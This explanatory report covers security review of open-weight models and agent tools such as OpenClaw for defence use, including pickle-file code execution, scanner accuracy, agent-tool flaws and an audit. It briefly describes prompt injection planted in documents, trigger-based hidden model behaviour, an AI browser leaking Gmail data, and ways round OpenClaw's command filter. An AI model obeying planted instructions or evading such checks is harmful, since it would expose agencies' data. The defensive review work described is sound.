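# Security review of open-weight AI models and open-source agent tools for defence and government use

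## What an agency takes in when it adopts an open model or agent

Defence ministries and other government agencies have begun to download artificial intelligence models built by others and run them on their own computers. These are usually large language models, which are programs that have learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it. Agencies often pair the model with an agent tool, which is software that lets the model open files, run commands, send messages, look at the results and choose the next step. Security review checks these components before they reach a government network. It covers the files, the source code, the model's behaviour, resistance to attack and origin, and the other software that comes with the model or tool.

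Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produced. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users can alter such a model directly, remove its safety controls and run it without a commercial provider. An agency that adopts one gains control but also takes on checks that a provider might otherwise have made.

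A hypothetical defence office receives thousands of documents a week, including field reports, contracts and forwarded emails, on a network with no internet connection. The office wants an open-weight model, run by an open-source agent tool, to read and categorise each document, move it to the right folder and flag anything urgent for a person. The task is routine, but the system would read everything the office receives and have permission to move files, so the security staff want to know exactly what they would be adding to the network.

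### The parts list

Most of what the office installs, by size, is weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion of them according to Z.ai's own repository, *GLM-5*, or 753 billion according to the chip maker NVIDIA's page for the model (2026). At two bytes a number, that is about 1.5 terabytes. A person can open the files and see the names of layers and very long arrays of numbers, but nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do. The files don't contain written rules such as "put contracts in folder B", so if training had taught the model to misfile every document that mentions a certain ship, a reviewer could not find that by reading them.

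Besides the weights, an agency takes in some small text files and the code that loads the model. The configuration file specifies the model's architecture, such as the number of layers. Other files define how the software splits text into the pieces the model processes, and how it combines instructions and messages into a single input. A programmer can read all of the files and code. The configuration is short, but the loading code is longer because it usually belongs to a general library that supports many models.

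The name "GLM-5.2" on an approval form does not establish which files the reviewers examined, because Z.ai publishes the model both at full precision and in a compressed form, FP8, which stores most numbers in one byte. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, tested the compressed form because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that one to users. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled, and results obtained through another provider's service might differ.

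The agent tool is ordinary software, and people can read its source code. OpenClaw, a popular example, began as a weekend project by the developer Peter Steinberger and now belongs to a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation. Its central program, the Gateway, connects models, messaging channels and tools. A copy of the repository from August 2026 records 80,789 commits, or saved changes, so there is a great deal to read. Reviewers also cannot tell from the code alone how the tool will behave in a given office, because that depends on its settings. OpenClaw's readme warns that tools in the main session run directly on the host computer unless the user configures sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off area. The office's settings therefore belong on the parts list along with the code.

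The agency also takes in packages, which are pieces of other people's software that the agent tool and the loading code need to run. OpenClaw needs Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, and its standard installer fetches what it requires over the internet. The model needs a separate set of packages, much of it in Python. Reviewers can in principle read most packages, but some arrive in compiled form, which is far harder to follow than source code. The standard installer fails on the isolated network, so someone must bring every package across deliberately, which gives them a useful opportunity to list them.

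Add-ons are easy to underrate because they are easier to read. OpenClaw's *Works with everything* distinguishes three kinds: tools are actions that the model can call, skills give it a repeatable workflow, and plugins add capabilities to the running program. A skill is mostly plain English. OpenClaw's *Skills* describes it as a folder containing a file of instructions on how and when the agent should use its tools. The folder can also hold scripts, and the instruction file can specify further programs to install. Users can get skills from a public registry called ClawHub, a code repository or a local folder.

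A skill for sorting documents can be written in plain language that a clerk would understand, but it has much the same power as code because the model acts on it. An April 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation advises: "Treat third-party skills as untrusted code. Read them before enabling." The agent can also write its own skills through a feature called Skill Workshop, which lets it save and update its instructions with immediate effect. If an office leaves this feature on, the agent could end up running instructions that differ from the ones the office approved.

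The last part is the data. Most software processes a document without following instructions written in it. A language model receives its instructions and the document as text in the same input, so it may follow a sentence in the document as if it were an instruction. CAISI tests for this by planting attacks in synthetic emails, calendar events and documents and checking whether the agent follows them. An office wants the system because its clerks cannot read every document in the queue, so they cannot check each one for attacks first.

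### What the word "open" covers

People use the word "open" for very different selections from this list. For ordinary software, the meaning is fairly settled. Open-source software comes with human-readable code and a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and redistribute it. Source-available software lets outsiders read the code but withholds at least one of the other freedoms, for instance by forbidding commercial use or the sharing of altered copies. A reviewer can examine either kind, but a source-available licence may prevent an agency from fixing a flaw and sharing the fixed version with another agency.

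The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, has a separate definition for AI. It defines an open-source AI system as one that anyone may use for any purpose, study, modify and share. The definition also requires access to the materials a developer would use to change the system: the parameters (which include the weights), the complete code for training and running it, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The same conditions apply to anything offered as an "open-source model" or "open-source weights". An open-weight release may supply the parameters and little else.

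The definition does not require developers to provide training data that they cannot lawfully share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges the objection that anything short of full access compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. It replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and keep it out of fields such as medicine. The reply seems fair as an argument about licensing, but the objection is stronger for a security reviewer, who cannot search a description of a dataset for planted examples.

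The same document explains why experience with open-source software is a poor guide to model weights. Developers wrote the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, as code that others can study and reliably rebuild into the program that runs. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, often in ways that its makers cannot predict or explain, and they struggle to repeat the training reliably.

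When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. These models are now old, and the Initiative stresses that the results are not certifications. Still, four of the five models that passed came from research groups, while technology companies released all those that failed.

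GLM-5.2 also fails to meet the Initiative's definition, so "open-weight" is the accurate term for it. Its MIT License is one of the most permissive licences, and lets the document-sorting office use, alter and pass on the model as it likes. But the definition also requires information about the training data, and NVIDIA's page lists the data's size, and how Z.ai collected and labelled it, as "Undisclosed".

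OpenClaw is a different kind of mixed case. Its code carries the same MIT License and is open source by any standard, but a user can connect it to Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are closed models on other companies' servers. The user then cannot inspect or keep the model that chooses the agent's next step. Without an internet connection, the office would have to use a local model, which removes this problem as long as the office stays offline. Elsewhere, a change of settings is enough to make a system of open components depend on a closed model, with no change to the tool's source code.

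### Why defence users want open components

The plainest reason to run a model locally is that the network may be unavailable. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) point out in *EdgeRunner 20B* that cloud services need a working data centre and a working connection to it, and that an enemy can destroy either. Even in peacetime, security rules keep classified data off public networks. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, which sells offline models to the military and so has an interest in the conclusion, but both premises are hard to dispute.

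Open weights also let a user change the model. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), such models appeal to organisations because they can tune them on their own data and run them on infrastructure they control. EdgeRunner took gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 1.6 million question-and-answer records it had generated from military documents. It then compared the tuned model with GPT-5, at the time OpenAI's leading closed model, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The tuned model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

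The company calls this parity. The ties deserve some caution because three of the four question sets are small. At medium effort, the tuned model's error rate on the 142 cyber operations questions was 39 per cent higher than GPT-5's, but this still counted as a tie. EdgeRunner also keeps the questions secret on national security grounds, although US military members and civil servants may ask to audit them. The experiment does show that a company can reshape an open-weight model for military work without the original developer's involvement, so the weights a reviewer finds on the office's server may be ones that no one else has tested.

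The third reason is freedom to change supplier, which became the most prominent reason in Washington in 2026. On 1 May the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In the release, the department promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock" but does not mention open models.

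Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called open source a new effort at the department and said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". This was an obvious reference to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with which the department had fallen out. A supplier can stop serving a closed model, but it cannot take back weights that the customer already holds.

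The open-model part of these agreements was smaller in May than it sounded. NVIDIA's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot, and those already existed. Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, had not yet released an open-weight model. Its first, Beam, came out in October, and Turing Post dates the release of the weights to 16 October, more than five months after the announcement. Some of the eight companies were also still settling contract details on the day of the announcement. The agreements are good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but weaker evidence of what it was running at the time.

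US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, goes further. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command is building infrastructure to switch between models whatever their vendor or country of origin, in case its operators want "an open-source made-in-China model". This was a remark in an interview and not a written rule. If the command acts on it, review becomes a recurring job, because each swap brings in a new set of weights about which the last review established very little. (Novotny's "open-source", like Michael's, probably means open-weight.)

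EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Releases “WarClaw” for Agentic Decision Dominance at the Tactical Edge* describes WarClaw as a "hardened" layer built on OpenClaw that searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings on local machines without an internet connection. In Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, the company's founder says that the agents cannot choose a strategy without the operator's permission and that people can audit how they work. The company has military customers and says that the US Navy has given its wider platform an authority to operate, the formal permission to run on a government network.

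All statements about WarClaw's security come from the vendor. The announcement does not explain what "hardened" involves, name the model inside or specify whether WarClaw's code is public. OpenClaw's licence allows a company to build a closed product on top of it, so a buyer who has read OpenClaw's source may not have read WarClaw's.

The document-sorting office must do the same review whether it buys such a product or assembles its own. Its reviewers must scan the model files for hidden code that runs when they are loaded, read the agent tool's source for flaws, and test the weights for behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. They must also attack the whole system to find out whether an outsider can steer it, trace where each part came from, and check which packages and add-ons are included.

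## Scanning model files for code that runs on loading

Whether the document-sorting office can safely open a file of weights depends on the file's format. Some formats store only numbers (the weights) and labels, while others store instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file, and an attacker can put harmful instructions among them. File scanning automatically checks for such instructions before anyone loads the model.

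### How opening a file can run a program

A running program holds a model in memory as an object, which is data linked to the code that works on it. A language model's object contains layers, which contain settings and arrays of numbers. The object disappears when the program stops. Saving the model means writing a description of the object to disk so that another program can rebuild it.

Python, the language most AI developers use, has a format for this called pickle. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for a simple machine inside Python. Some instructions create plain values, such as numbers or text, and place them on a pile. Others import a function by name. Another calls that function with values from the pile as input and puts the result on the pile. When the sequence ends, the top item on the pile is the rebuilt object.

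Pickle files can contain function calls because some objects need them to load correctly. An object that reads its weights from a separate file, for example, has to read them again when someone loads it. The programmer can therefore specify a function and its inputs, which pickle writes into the saved file, and Python calls that function on loading. Python does not check that the function has anything to do with the model, so someone who writes a pickle file by hand can name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply any command as its input. The command runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file, before the model processes any documents. Researchers have found pickle files that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer, and specialists have publicly warned about the format since 2011.

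A safetensors file cannot call a function when it is loaded, because the format has no instruction for doing so. The file holds the values of the weights and the labels needed to find them, and the loader copies the numbers into place. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, released the format in September 2022. Outside auditors have examined the format.

A format with a reputation for safety can still be unsafe, though. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the format of Keras, another library for building models. Keras files contain a model's weights and a description of its structure, which the library uses to rebuild that structure. The flaw, which became public in early 2025, let a file run code during this step even when the user had switched on Keras's safe mode.

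Pickle is still common, but perhaps less so among new models. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age and relied on file extensions, while Qin, Li and colleagues looked only at recent ones and checked doubtful files individually. The pickle files in the recent repositories include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

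An office that wants a large language model can probably refuse pickle files with little inconvenience, because developers released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as safetensors files. Modified versions can reintroduce the risk, since people who train these models further sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings. Publishers who convert an older model to safetensors also often leave the pickle version in the same repository. The office should therefore copy only the files it means to load, not the whole repository.

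### Code shipped beside the weights

The general library that loads the weights contains the code for common model designs. A model with a new design, such as a new way of tracking word order, may need code the library lacks, so its developers put their own Python files in the repository next to the weights.

Hugging Face's Transformers library has an option called `trust_remote_code`. If the user turns it on, the library downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the user's permissions, even if the model's weights are in the safetensors format. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*. Some users wrongly believe that the option only lets the library read descriptive information about the model.

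Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. Of those models, 64.4 per cent generate text, which is the kind the office wants. The share was 4.65 per cent on ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, and all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub relied on custom code. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), PyTorch Hub's loading command downloads a repository and runs its code without any automated scan or integrity check. Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face had a documented system for automatic security scanning, and none ran custom code in a sandbox.

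Scanners made for model files are little help with this code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four and got no findings in the parts that can run on loading, because these tools mainly examine saved models. General-purpose code checkers produced many findings, but few that a reviewer could act on. One of them, Bandit, flagged 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78 per cent of its findings there were uses of `assert`, an ordinary Python statement that checks whether a condition holds. More than 98 per cent of the alerts from another checker, CodeQL, concerned a single weakness in how programs compare secret values. YARA searches for the signatures of known malware, and 83 per cent of its matches were for a file format used in 3D drawings.

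About 65 per cent of the weaknesses that the checker Semgrep classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of saved data, much of it pickle, so custom code can bring back the problem that safetensors removed. But all these tools are better at finding careless mistakes than deliberate attacks, because a competent attacker can avoid such mistakes.

An attacker may not need the loading mechanism, as a case from May 2026 shows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word and included a Python file, `loader.py`, that fetched a program for stealing information from Windows computers. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* explains, the page told users to run the script themselves, so leaving `trust_remote_code`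 off would not have protected anyone who followed the instructions. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number.

The office can avoid most of this by choosing a model that its approved library supports without extra code. If it can't, someone has to read the Python files.

### Lists, context and isolation

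The simplest scanners check a model file against a blocklist of functions it should not use. ModelScan, which Hugging Face has integrated into its site, works this way. A blocklist misses any dangerous function its makers did not think to include, which was the most common reason for ModelScan's misses when Kellas and colleagues tested it. Blocklists also raise false alarms, because some listed functions have legitimate uses.

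An allowlist names the functions a file may use and blocks all others. PyTorch's weights-only loader works this way and has been the default since version 2.6. It blocked every malicious file in the same test but also rejected more than a third of the harmless ones. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4 per cent contained at least one model the loader would reject. Flair, a text-processing library, turns off the weights-only loader because its own models will not load otherwise, so its users have to rely on scanners.

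PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, is meant to make allowlists more precise by generating one for each library. It analyses the source code of the library that created the model. Starting from the definition of the model's class, it collects the types of object that the class can contain and the functions that Python needs to rebuild them. It then produces a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of functions it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle loader enforces both lists.

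If a file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in its place and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This is sensible because many files contain leftover training records that nobody needs. PickleBall loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless models, against 62.3 per cent for PyTorch's loader, and typically added less than 2 per cent to loading time. It loaded only 19 of 63 models from YOLO, a popular image-recognition family. Most of those files refer to their own code by inconsistent names, which did not match the list.

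Scanners that rely on function names also have trouble with YOLO files, which use a general Python function for fetching a named part of an object. An attacker could use the same function. In Qin and colleagues' survey, Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 files "unsafe", most of them YOLO variants. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour.

The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, uses a form of static analysis, which examines what a file would do without running it. DITTO steps through the pickle instructions but replaces each risky import or call with a symbol that records what would have happened. It then discards the routine steps, which cuts the material by almost 90 per cent, and passes the rest to a language model, which assesses whether the steps look like rebuilding a model or like an attack.

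This brought false alarms down to 0.7 per cent with no misses, but the result depends heavily on which language model makes the assessment. DITTO uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With GPT-4.1-nano instead, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them demonstrations that do no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. In 7 of the 20 false alarms the researchers examined, the language model's verdict contradicted its own written reasoning. An agency that approves this type of scanner has to approve a specific language model with it.

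Reviewers can also run the file in isolation and watch what it does. Digregorio and colleagues built a tool, RE-MOAT, that loads a model and records every request the process makes to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to a network. It compares these requests with lists of what loading normally involves. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries, because loading one model is much like loading another. RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in one test, including four that used a Keras weakness not yet public at the time. An older tool, ModelTracer, also runs the file but looks only for a few suspicious actions. Like a blocklist of functions, it can miss attacks that use anything not on its list, and it missed nearly half the malicious files in Kellas and colleagues' test.

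| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or refused | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist of functions | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelTracer | Isolation, blocklist of actions | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 | Kellas and colleagues |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Allowlist of functions | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 | Kellas and colleagues |
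| PickleScan | Blocklist and allowlist | 0% | 28.7% | Qin and colleagues |
| DITTO | Static analysis of context | 0 of 92 | About 7 of 959 | Qin and colleagues |
| RE-MOAT | Isolation, allowlist of actions | 0 of 59 (21 of 80 by earlier labels) | 0 of 275 (0 of 254) | Digregorio and colleagues |

RE-MOAT has two results because the researchers disagreed with earlier work about what counts as malicious. They relabelled 21 files as harmless, 18 of which do little more than print a message. Under the earlier labels, RE-MOAT missed 26.2 per cent of the malicious files. The relabelling is reasonable, since printing a message does no harm, but a reviewer would still want to know about such a file because loading weights doesn't require printing anything.

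Running a file in isolation shows only what it did on that occasion. The team left three malicious files out of this comparison because their harmful code needed Windows and the test machine ran Linux. In a larger survey, they had to exclude 10,815 of 88,789 files that needed extra software to run, and they did not collect any file above 16 gibibytes. The survey also covered only loading, although some attacks begin when the model processes its first input.

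The table also needs some caution because the teams that built PickleBall, DITTO and RE-MOAT ran the tests in which their tools did best. A tool's settings also affect its results. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling, an allowlist tool, flagged 99.5 per cent of harmless files, while Digregorio and colleagues got 37.8 per cent using the earlier labels. The teams tested different collections, but the likelier explanation for the gap is that one used Fickling's very strict default list and the other used its protection for loading models.

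### How many alarms are real

The test collections contain far more malicious files than a public site does. A quarter of the files in Kellas and colleagues' collection were malicious. To get a more realistic figure, Digregorio and colleagues ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. It flagged 23 files, about 3 in 10,000, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. The true share could be higher, because they did not inspect the files that passed.

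Suppose a site holds a million files, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 99 per cent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It catches 99 malicious files and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Someone then has to check 10,098 alarms to find the 99 malicious files, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the scanner is right about 99 per cent of all files.

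The effect on actual tools can be large. In Kellas and colleagues' test, 75 of ModelScan's 91 alarms (82 per cent) were correct. With the same error rates on the imaginary site, it would raise about 89 true alarms and 63,500 false ones, so only about one alarm in 700 would be correct. The share would fall because malicious files are much rarer on the site than in the test.

Alarms are informative only when false alarms are about as rare as attacks. RE-MOAT may have achieved this for code that runs on loading. It raised no false alarms in roughly 78,000 files, which by the usual statistical rule of thumb suggests a rate below about 1 in 26,000. Even at that rate, it would raise fewer than 40 false alarms on the imaginary site.

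The document-sorting office has an easier job than Hugging Face because it has only a few files to check. It can investigate every alarm by hand, as Kellas and colleagues did for one Flair model by reading the file's instructions and then checking the library's source code to see whether those instructions belonged there. A file that passes the scan is also less likely to be malicious. On the imaginary site, the chance falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million, because only one of the 989,902 files that pass is malicious. That calculation applies to a file picked at random, but attackers can build files that get past a particular scanner, and one targeting a defence office has good reason to try.

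### What the published counts measure

People can easily mistake a large number of alarms for a large number of attacks. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that the security company Protect AI had identified "over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models" on Hugging Face. The source, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" rather than files. An issue is one finding, and these models averaged almost seven each. Palo Alto Networks, which now hosts Protect AI's public database of results, lists five findings for one test repository.

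Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025. It treats any ability to run code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as innocent. That is a reasonable policy for a scanner, but it means that the total of flagged files includes many that were not made for an attack. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains that the database grades models as safe, suspicious or unsafe and that users can dispute a finding. Fedasiuk cites the total as evidence that backdoors hidden in weights are more than a theoretical problem, but it is very weak evidence for that because it mostly counts ways to run code.

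The word "vulnerable" presents the same difficulty. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged models from this database. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1 per cent, in 5,040 repositories. The most mentioned model is one that Hugging Face uses for its own testing. The flagged model that developers most often used as a base for new models is Ultralytics' YOLO11, which Qin and colleagues examined and judged harmless. The study is therefore good evidence of how widely flagged models have spread, but weaker evidence of how widely dangerous ones have.

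Nguyen and colleagues identified 533 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that would let harmful code in a saved file run. In 261 of them, the developer had omitted or switched off a safeguard that the library offers, and in the other 272 the loading function had no such safeguard. None of the recurring patterns they found in the code included a check that the file was the one the developer expected. The office controls its own loading script, so it can accept only safetensors files and leave `trust_remote_code` off. Neither restriction depends on a scanner recognising an attack.

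## Reviewing the source code of an agent tool

File scanning is little help with an agent tool because instructions to run commands, which are a warning sign in a model file, are a normal part of the tool. The document-sorting office needs to know whether the tool runs commands only when it should, so somebody has to review its source code. This means examining the human-readable code, by eye or with software, for flaws and deliberately harmful code.

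### Ways to review code

Reviewers often do threat modelling before they read much code. They list what the system has to protect, who might attack it and where outside data comes in, then work out what an attacker could reach from there. The office's list would include its personnel files, the forwarded emails from strangers and the agent's permission to move files. Threat modelling can reveal a bad design that no single line of code would show. For example, if one agent handles both public enquiries and personnel files, an attacker who gains control of it through an enquiry can reach the files, even if the code has no mistakes. The security company Trail of Bits combined threat modelling with test attacks on Comet, an AI browser assistant from Perplexity, and found four techniques that could make it leak a user's private Gmail data.

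Manual reading is good at finding code that works as its author intended but rests on a bad assumption. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw decided whose messages to accept on the chat service Nextcloud Talk. Operators could list approved senders, but the code accepted a match on either the sender's permanent ID or their display name, which any user can change. Somebody who changed their display name to "alice" could therefore give orders to an agent meant only for Alice. OpenClaw's automated tests passed because they checked that matching by name worked, not that it was safe. When the developers fixed the same flaw in the Telegram connection, they had to reverse a test that had treated it as a feature.

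Static analysis works on source code as well as on model files, and is much faster than reading the code. Tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep can trace data from where it enters a program to where the program uses it, and flag dangerous patterns. This suits flaws like one listed in GitLab's database of security advisories. OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.9 built a transcript file's path from a session name without checking the name. Someone with the gateway password could supply a name such as `../../etc/passwd` and reach a system file outside the intended folder. Static analysis would probably have missed the display-name flaw, because somebody would first have had to write a rule specifying which field reliably identifies a person.

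Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. It suits code that unpacks complicated files, such as the PDFs and attachments in the office's queue. Setting up a good fuzzing campaign used to take skilled researchers weeks, but Trail of Bits reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, built one for the compression library zlib in a day. Fuzzing depends on a visible sign of failure, such as the crash that a memory error often causes. It would miss a tool moving a file for the wrong person, because the program keeps running normally.

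In AI-assisted review, a language model reads the code, suggests possible flaws and often writes a test to confirm them. It can look for all the faults above, including those that cause no crash. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude found 493 issues in 25 projects. They included silently disabled protections, and weaknesses that led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. This method usually fails by producing a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose" of findings that overstretched maintainers have to sort through.

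### Flaws that researchers had already found in OpenClaw

OpenClaw had a long record of flaws before Trail of Bits audited it. Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, counted 470 security advisories (notices about individual flaws) between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The Gateway accounted for 121 and the connections to messaging services for 119. The office doesn't need most of those connections, because its network has no internet access. In *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, Constantin (2026) quotes the researcher Halvar Flake as saying that "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." The attack surface is everything an attacker can get at, and leaving out unnecessary parts of a tool shrinks it without anyone having to find the flaws in those parts.

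Another 77 advisories concerned the filter that decides which commands the agent may run. The filter compared the text of a command with a list of approved ones, but people can write the same command in many ways. An attacker could cause a mismatch between the command the filter checked and what the computer would run by splitting the command over two lines, abbreviating an option or using BusyBox, a single program that contains many others.

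Some flaws are much worse in combination, which a table of flaws by severity would not reveal. Suwansathit and colleagues show how three flaws, each of moderate or high severity, together let a request from the model run code on the host computer without a login. In one of the three, the request could specify the address of the Gateway, and the software sent its access token to whatever address it received. An attacker who could influence the request could therefore collect the token.

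The researchers attribute many of OpenClaw's security problems to a design in which each part made its own security decisions. Thirteen advisories concerned the use of changeable names to identify senders on messaging services. They argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all thirteen.

Many of the reports OpenClaw receives describe no flaw. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project had received 1,309 reports by 30 April, of which it had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. (The 470 in the Texas A&M study are therefore probably published ones.) The project rejected 95 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. Steinberger has an interest in calling reports invalid, but some of the example reports, such as "plugins execute code", are hard to defend.

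OpenClaw's maintainers judge each vulnerability report against a written trust model. Under this model, each agent serves one trusted person, and anyone who shares the agent shares its access. If six clerks used the same agent and one could reach another's files through it, the maintainers would not count that as a flaw. An agency should read the trust model before the code, because a tool that meets its maintainers' standard may not meet the agency's.

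### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw published a recap of an audit by Trail of Bits under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. According to OpenAI, each engagement begins with a consultation with the maintainers, and security engineers check the findings before passing them on. In the programme's first week, Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes.

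Researchers searched OpenClaw's code with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and specialists from Trail of Bits reviewed the results. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the recap, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. They appear in 27 private advisories. The maintainers fixed all "actionable" issues in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS.

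An agency that wants to rely on the audit should ask which version the auditors examined, what they left out and whether "actionable" covers all 24 flaws. OpenAI, which sponsored the audit, has an interest in the result because it supports OpenClaw and Steinberger runs a team there. However, Trail of Bits is a separate company, and the 24 confirmed flaws suggest that it didn't cover up OpenClaw's problems.

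A few kinds of fault kept recurring. In one, the user's permissions sometimes failed to carry over from one step of a request to the next. For example, a clerk who is not allowed to see personnel files might ask the agent to summarise everything about a certain officer. The agent splits up the job and gives the search to a helper program. If the tool passes on the question without the clerk's restrictions, the helper searches with the agent's full access, and the summary includes the personnel file.

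OpenClaw also had several internal names for the same thing. For example, the office might forbid the agent to open a folder called "Legal", which the tool also lists as folder 12. If the rule covers only the name "Legal", a request for folder 12 goes through. An earlier advisory in GitLab's database describes the opposite mistake. OpenClaw sorted some lists in its sandbox settings before calculating a short fingerprint of the settings, so two groups of settings that differed only in the order of those lists' items got the same fingerprint, even when the order mattered.

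In other cases, the tool checked one thing and acted on another. For example, the office's agent might get permission to move `report.pdf` to a shared folder. If another program puts a secret document under that name after the check, the tool moves the secret document. The security tracker for NixOS, a version of Linux, lists a related flaw in OpenClaw. A caller with limited permissions could do more than the approval allowed by exploiting differences between the settings on the Gateway and those on the machine running the command.

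The audit also dealt with access that is withdrawn during a task. For example, an agent might start sorting 4,000 documents at nine o'clock, and at ten the security officer might remove its access to one folder because of a leak. If the tool checks permissions only at the start, the agent keeps reading that folder until the job ends. The tool therefore needs to recheck permissions throughout long tasks so that a withdrawal takes effect at once.

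None of these faults would normally crash the program, and each line of code involved can look correct on its own, which probably helps explain why they were missed. By the spring, OpenClaw's maintainers were already scanning new code with CodeQL, Semgrep and OpenAI's AI scanner, Codex Security.

A fix can also be incomplete. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested fixes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six serious flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Trail of Bits argues that this benchmark misrepresents AI patching and has published its own data from Patch the Planet and its consulting work. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet work for 1Password, a security company, and Trail of Bits uses AI to fix its clients' code, so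 both sides have a stake in the dispute. Newer models have also come out since. The office can avoid relying on either side by trying the original attack, and variations on it, against the fixed version once the details are public.

### Why a review expires

OpenClaw had received about 80,000 commits since Steinberger started the project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. That is an average of roughly 290 a day up to 26 August 2026. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each commit would need about 24 hours to read one day's changes.

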